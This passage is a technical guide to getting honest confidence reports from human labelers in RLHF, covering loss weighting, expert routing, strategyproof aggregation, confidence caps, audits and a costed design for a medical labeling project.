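4. Add a few questions for which the requester knows the honest report, such as a stated probability to repeat or an invented drug name.
5. Continue long enough for people to learn how the payments work, and compare early reports with late ones.

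The last step matters because a short trial could favor the wrong scheme. In the urn experiment, the group with feedback looked as honest as the best group for the first two rounds, and only later got worse.

Overconfidence is a labeler's average confidence minus their accuracy. A labeler who is 85% confident on average and right 75% of the time is overconfident by 10 points. Opposite errors can cancel out in this average. If a labeler reports 50% confidence on half the items and 90% on the other half, but is right 70% of the time in each half, their measured overconfidence is zero. The requester should therefore also compare confidence with accuracy at each confidence level.

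Labelers can become better calibrated without becoming more honest. Suppose they believe they are 90% likely to be right but are actually right 75% of the time. If they hedge in response to the payment numbers and report 75%, they will look perfectly calibrated. An expert who is right 95% of the time could hedge in the same way and report 80%. The questions with stated probabilities can distinguish hedging from honest reporting, because people who read "90%" and report 75% are either hedging or have misunderstood the task.

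To estimate how many labelers the trial needs, suppose that accuracy is about 75%, that true overconfidence typically varies by 12 points from one labeler to another, and that the requester wants to detect a 5-point difference between two schemes. With g gold questions per labeler, each group needs about

15.7 × (0.12² + 0.75 × 0.25/g) / 0.05²

people. The 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With 10 gold questions each, a group needs about 208 labelers. With 50 questions it needs 114, and with 200 it still needs 96. Beyond about 50 questions, recruiting more people helps much more than testing the same people for longer.

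A payment scheme can seem to make people more honest when it only causes overconfident people to leave. Suppose each group starts with 100 labelers, 30 of whom overstate their confidence by 30 points while the others are accurate, so average overconfidence is 9 points. If one scheme drives away 20 of the 30 and nobody's reports change, the average among those who stay falls to 10 × 30/80 = 3.75 points. A requester might welcome that result, but not if the scheme also drove away experts. If everyone answers some gold questions for flat pay before the schemes begin, the requester can see which kinds of labelers leave and how the reports of those who stay change.

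The requester should also count the full cost of each scheme, including bonuses, gold questions, explanations and time. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, participants in the truth-serum groups took 14% longer than the others. The extra time may reflect greater care, but a requester who pays by the hour would pay for it. The fairest way to compare schemes is by the cost of reaching the same accuracy after combining labels, since a scheme that costs more per label may need fewer labels.

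Finally, the trial has to include whatever labelers will stand to gain from exaggerating in the real project, such as access to better-paid work.

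## Using self-assessments in training without giving a reason to inflate them

If a confidence score changes how a model learns, it gives labelers influence over the model, and some may want that influence more than the pay.

### How a report enters training

A reward model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labelers' choices. Let d be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the other one, and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) be the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to that choice. The usual loss for one comparison is −ln σ(d), which falls as the chosen answer's lead grows. A requester can add a self-assessment in three ways:

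- A weight w changes the loss to −w ln σ(d). A weight of 3 has the same effect as entering the comparison three times.
- A soft label q, the probability that the choice is right, changes it to −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d).
- A margin m changes it to −ln σ(d − m), so the model needs a bigger lead to reach the same loss.

With a soft label, the loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, so the best lead d is ln(q/(1 − q)), the same log-odds formula that gave the best weights for votes. A report of 70% trains the model towards a lead of 0.85 and a report of 99% towards 4.6, while no lead is large enough for a report of 100%. In practice, soft labels usually come from votes, according to *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). If seven people out of ten choose an answer, q is 70%. Using one labeler's stated confidence takes one label instead of ten but relies on that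 person's honesty and calibration.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that developers have used for each method. The table shows how strongly one comparison pushes the two scores apart at those values.

| Method | Lowest grade, scores equal | Highest grade, scores equal | Highest grade, lead already 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
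| Weight of 1 to 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| Margin of 0 to 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Soft label of 65% to 95% | 0.15 | 0.45 | about 0 |

A labeler who always chooses the highest grade instead of the lowest therefore triples their initial influence under weights or soft labels, and nearly doubles it under margins. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) prefers weights to margins and suggests that they are more robust to labeling errors. When the model already favors the right answer by 1 point, the loss is 2.13 with a margin of 3 and 0.94 with a weight of 3. But if a labeler gives the highest grade to the wrong answer and the model favors the right one by 3 points, the loss is 9.15 with the weight and 6.00 with the margin. Weights therefore look less safe when some of the strongest grades are false.

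Afsharrad and colleagues instead have the model learn how large a lead goes with each grade. They tested this on six combinations of model and dataset. On one benchmark, their method had the best average for three combinations, weights for two, and soft labels for one. Shifting the labels by one grade, even all of them, hardly changed performance because the learned cutoffs shifted too. If everyone on a team inflated by one grade, it would therefore do little harm. Shared cutoffs can't correct for one labeler who inflates while the others are honest, so the requester would need separate cutoffs for each person, as in the summarization project.

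As with the *Llama 2* grades, the requester has to distinguish how certain the rater is from how much better the preferred answer is. If a rater is 99% confident in a slight preference, using that confidence as a soft label would teach the model that the preferred answer is much better. The requester should therefore ask about both, and use only the size of the difference to set a margin.

### Sending questions to the better labeler

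A requester can also use information about competence before anyone answers. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, added a number β to the Bradley–Terry model to represent a labeler's reliability, which they call rationality:

P(labeler prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b))),

where a and b are the true scores. A labeler with β = 0 is guessing. If A is better by 1 point, a labeler with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time and one with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β vary with the question, so a cardiologist could have a high β for heart drugs and a low one for skin creams.

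Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four labelers with different specialties, who taught a program to balance a pole on a cart and to make a figure walk. Sending each question to the most expert labeler instead of a random one raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on the first task and from 259 to 890 on the second. The walking result is convincing, but each average comes from only five runs, and the pole results varied so much between runs that chance could explain the difference. The program was also given every labeler's true β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is impossible with real people.

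*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty for asking questions and let the program decide when to ask and whom. In the main simulation, the program recommended AI conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were more relevant. One professor answered at random, one was barely better than random and one was nearly always right. The program earned more reward when it could choose which professor to ask. When the professor was picked at random instead, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

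Freedman and colleagues also point out that the most accurate labeler isn't always the most informative. A labeler who never makes mistakes chooses the better answer every time, whether it leads by 1 point or 3. A labeler with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time when it leads by 1 point and 95% when it leads by 3, so how often they make mistakes indicates the size of the difference. To benefit from this, the requester has to ask about the same kind of comparison many times. The labeler also can't be too unreliable. At β = 0.01 the two figures are 50.2% and 50.7%, and distinguishing them would take tens of thousands of answers.

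Freedman and colleagues estimate β by giving several labelers the same comparison and taking the log-odds of choosing the better answer. If one labeler gets a question right 90% of the time and another 60%, their estimates are 2.20 and 0.41. They warn that biased estimates could lead a system to consult some groups of people too rarely. More recently, *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined estimates of labelers' reliability with a method for choosing the questions the system is least sure about. It names healthcare as a field where reliable labelers are scarce, but its feedback was again simulated.

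How much an expert is worth paying depends on what the same accuracy would cost from less accurate labelers. Nine labelers who are each 70% accurate and make independent mistakes reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. A single labeler with 90% accuracy is therefore worth up to nine times what one of them is paid per answer, or more if the nine tend to make the same mistakes.

If the requester assigns questions by measured accuracy instead of claimed expertise, people can't get extra work by exaggerating. But the requester then has to give newcomers some questions at random so they can build a record.

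### Labelers who want to influence the model

The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst outputs doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. Weighting ratings by stated confidence would remove that reassurance. If honest labelers correctly report 80% accuracy, each gets a log-odds weight of 1.39. A saboteur who claims 99.9% gets a weight of 6.9 and outvotes four of them. The weight has no upper limit, so a saboteur who claims 99.9999% outvotes nine.

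Sincere labelers have a similar temptation to exaggerate. If a requester averages ten people's probabilities and the other nine average 50%, a labeler who believes 70% can raise the result to 52% by reporting 70%, or to 55% by reporting 100%. The side-benefit formula for stated confidence also applies here, but the benefit is influence, and the requester can't estimate its dollar value.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, make labelers earn their influence. In each round, labelers state the probability that one answer is better, and the system takes a weighted average. After customers have used the model, the system learns which answer really was better and updates each labeler's weight:

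new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The squared error is the same as in the quadratic scoring rule, so labelers expect to keep the most weight by reporting what they believe. Hao and Duan also compare the system's total squared error with that of the best single labeler. The system's extra error over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average extra error per round shrinks towards zero, whereas with equal weights it may not shrink.

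The method is slow. For five labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. A well-calibrated labeler who is always 90% sure has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. After ten rounds, the first labeler has only 1.2 times the weight of the second, and after 100 rounds about seven times. Hao and Duan suggest weekly rounds, so 100 rounds would take nearly two years.

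The proof assumes that labelers want as much total weight as possible and that the correct answers eventually become known. Neither assumption fits a medical project well. Customers often can't tell whether a dose was right, and a saboteur wants weight only to give wrong answers more influence. Someone who answered honestly for 50 rounds and then reported wrong answers with certainty would still have more than half of their earlier weight five rounds later. Hao and Duan tested the method only on simulated labelers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) extends the approach to workers who want either influence or payment.

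### What truthfulness costs the trained model

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) object in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labelers care about how the final model behaves, not about their weight in an average. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeler can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other labelers do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example of how misreporting works. Suppose one labeler values only detail and another only warmth. Answer A has half a unit of each, and answer B has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. With honest reports, the total value of A is 1 and that of B is 0.75, so the system chooses A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the total for A falls to 0.5 and the system chooses B. That labeler's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75,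 while the other's falls from 0.5 to zero. The researchers prove that in the worst case, one misreporting labeler can make the trained model almost worthless to the group.

They also prove that preventing this completely can greatly reduce the average benefit. With k labelers, a strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or consider only two fixed options. With ten labelers, either kind of rule could deliver only a tenth of the best possible average benefit.

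They get around this by estimating how much each labeler values each feature of an answer, then taking the median for each feature. If three labelers value warmth at 6, 7 and 9, the median is 7, and the third can't raise it by claiming 10. Hao and Duan prove that a median fails in their own model, but they assume labelers have a different motive. Their labelers want the system to pick the number they report, so the person at 9 would say 7.

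The median method is only approximately strategyproof, because the system has to estimate people's values from a limited number of comparisons. If each of k labelers makes n comparisons of answers with d features, the limit on what a labeler can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n). The limit on how far the model can fall short of the best one has two parts, proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). To halve both parts, the requester would need four times as many labelers and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as much data. These are upper limits, so the amount of data actually needed could be much lower. The method also assumes that the model can have any combination of features, which is false when more detail means less brevity.

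*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removes the gain from exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. Each labeler only votes for one answer in each comparison, and the requester fixes everyone's voting weight before seeing any reports. But a majority with a slight preference can then override a minority with a very strong one, and the worst-case loss is unbounded. The loss was limited on four sets of real preferences, including 2,387 people's choices between model answers.

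Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF with one vote each already has this protection if labelers always choose the answer they prefer and the model faces the same mix of comparisons in training and in use. However, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier research showing that standard training can act like a Borda count, which scores each option by the number of comparisons it wins, and that this can reward misreporting. For example, if three labelers rank three answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C, then B wins by eight points to seven. If the two falsely say that C beats B, B drops to six points and A, the answer they prefer, wins. This misreporting works when a system always picks the top scorer, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues' result concerns a model that gives each answer in proportion to the votes.

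This matters most when labelers legitimately want different things. On a factual question, such as whether a dose is safe, the requester doesn't owe each labeler influence. It can check some of the answers and stop relying on labelers who get them wrong.

### Taking the reward out of exaggeration

Capping confidence is the simplest protection. Suppose one labeler claims 99% accuracy and two others honestly report 80%. Without a cap, the first labeler decides every question. If the requester treats any claim above 90% as 90%, the other two can outvote the first when they agree. The table shows how often the combined answer is right.

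| The labeler who claims 99% is really | No cap | Cap at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate | 99% | 96% |
| 60% accurate | 60% | 83% |

The cap loses about 3 points when the claim is true and gains 23 when it is false, so it is worthwhile if more than about one in eight people who make such claims are really 60% accurate.

The requester can also replace each report with the accuracy that usually goes with it. Suppose that when labelers in general say 90%, they are right 80% of the time, and that one labeler got 12 of 20 such answers right. Twenty answers are too few to rely on alone, so the requester can add 20 imaginary ones at the group's rate:

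(12 + 16) / (20 + 20) = 70%.

If a labeler is right 70% of the time when they report 90% confidence, their "90%" is counted as 70% in training. A labeler who claims 90% on everything gains nothing on average, because each claim is then counted as their overall accuracy.

Selective exaggeration is harder to stop. Suppose a labeler makes 300 claims of 95% confidence, of which 280 are honest and well calibrated and 20 are deliberately wrong. The labeler will be right 89% of the time, so a requester who checks 30 of the claims should expect about three errors instead of one or two, too small a difference to prove exaggeration. A cap limits the damage from each of the 20, and having a second person label important questions limits it further.

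Another approach ignores labelers' self-assessments and weights their feedback by their record. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability from people's votes and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to labelers who are inconsistent and to questions whose answers change with the wording. A company can't test anonymous chatbot users, so *Users as Annotators* (2025) filters and weights their choices using known differences in quality between models.

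*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A comparison with a weight of 1 counts fully, one with a weight of ½ has no effect, and one with a lower weight counts in reverse. No comparison can count more than an ordinary one, however sure the labeler was. Reversal could make use of the contractor who picks the worst answer on purpose, since consistently wrong choices are as informative as consistently right ones. But the method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and reduces the weight of those that don't fit the rest. If most labelers share a misconception about a drug, it could reverse the comparisons of the one pharmacologist who is right. For expert work, a labeler's record should come from gold questions and expert audits instead of agreement with other labelers.

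### Using confidence only to plan audits

A requester can also keep stated confidence out of training and use it to organize checks. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, developed such a method for auditing AI models. They sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight each group's accuracy by its share of all the answers:

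estimated accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share × accuracy in the sample).

The confidence needn't be calibrated, because it only determines which group an answer belongs to. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy on the test was 80.5%, the estimate from 200 checked answers was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when the researchers sampled each group in proportion to its size. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because it used too many checks on small groups. A random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence reduces the number of checks needed for the same accuracy by only about a fifth.

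The method carries over directly to labelers. Suppose someone gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are "sure", 300 "fairly sure" and 100 "unsure". The requester checks 60, 30 and 10 of them, and finds accuracies of 95%, 80% and 60%. The estimated overall accuracy is

0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%.

Proportional sampling also keeps people from avoiding audits by claiming to be sure, because every answer has the same 10% chance of being audited. If the requester checked mainly the unsure answers, labelers who disliked audits would soon stop admitting doubt. Unsure answers should still get a second opinion, but the requester can leave the result off the labeler's record.

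### A design for a medical feedback project

Suppose a company wants 60 clinicians to compare pairs of answers to medical questions. Together they will make 20,000 comparisons, including 2,000 gold questions, and each comparison will take six minutes. Each clinician earns $100 an hour, the minimum that Prolific recommends for healthcare professionals, so the labeling costs $200,000. The other prices below are illustrative.

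**What the company asks.** Before naming the project, it asks applicants for their licence number and how many of ten sample questions they would expect to get right in each of 20 medical subjects. For each comparison, it then asks:

1. Which answer is medically better?
2. How likely is your choice to be right, from 50% to 100%?
3. How large is the medical difference?
4. Which answer has the better manner?

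It doesn't ask for confidence on the last question, which is a matter of taste.

The company verifies every applicant's licence and confirms their identity by selfie at random moments during the work. Licensed applicants take a paid 20-question test with a pass mark of 15. About 2% of people answering by coin flip would pass, compared with 80% of people who are 80% accurate and 99% of those who are 90% accurate. Applicants then explain two of their answers in a short live conversation. The work measures competence better than the test does, because each clinician answers about 33 gold questions and pairs of specialists audit about 17 of the clinician's other comparisons, drawn equally often from every level of confidence.

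Hours and hourly pay don't depend on stated confidence, and the company guarantees each clinician's hours in advance. This removes both the ratchet effect and the reward for sounding sure. At the end, the company randomly picks one of each clinician's checked answers and uses the binarized scoring rule to decide whether they win $300. It tells clinicians only that accurate reports give them the best chance of winning, unless they ask for the formula. Adding 10 points to every report would cost a clinician only $3 on average, so the guarantee of hours matters more than the prize. The prize also rewards care, since a well-calibrated clinician wins 91% of the time at 90% accuracy and 76% of the time at 60% accuracy.

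The company corrects each stated confidence using the person's record, as described above, caps the result at 95%, and uses it as a soft label. It also trains a second reward model with equal weights, and keeps the confidence-based model only if it agrees with specialists more often than the second model does on comparisons neither has seen.

The company assigns most questions based on clinicians' records in each subject, but it assigns a tenth of the questions at random. The random questions let clinicians show skill in new subjects and help the company see whether its routing unfairly passes anyone over. When a clinician is less than 65% confident in an answer, it goes to a specialist for a second opinion, which doesn't affect the clinician's record.

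If 100 people apply, licence checks and tests cost about $23,000. Preparing 200 gold questions costs $9,000, with three specialists judging each one at $15 per judgment. The audits cost $30,000, prizes about $15,000, and second opinions on a tenth of the comparisons another $30,000. Together, these safeguards raise the cost of labeling by about half. The company could save the most by auditing less, but it would then depend on gold questions that labelers may learn to recognize.

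**What it watches for.** Each warning sign has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Warning sign | Possible causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises for weeks but accuracy doesn't | People think that sounding sure brings work | Repeat the guarantee and check that managers keep it |
| Much higher accuracy on gold questions than in audits | Leaked gold questions, or luck | Replace the questions and audit more |
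| Accuracy well below 50% | Sabotage, or a misread instruction | Set the labels aside and talk to the person |
| Confident errors mostly about one drug | An attempt to steer the model, or a sincere misconception | Have others relabel that subject |
| Very fast work with repetitive comments | Chatbot use, or long experience | Ask the person to explain some answers live |

An internal document from an OpenAI project, which Cox obtained, tells reviewers who suspect AI use to judge the overall pattern, not a single clue. The same caution applies to the other signs. If a clinician is right on 95% of 33 gold questions but only 70% of 17 audited answers, the gap is suspicious, but luck would produce one that large for roughly one honest clinician in 100. Auditing that person's next 30 comparisons is a fairer next step than dismissing them. It would cost $900 and reduce the uncertainty in their audited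 accuracy by about 40%.
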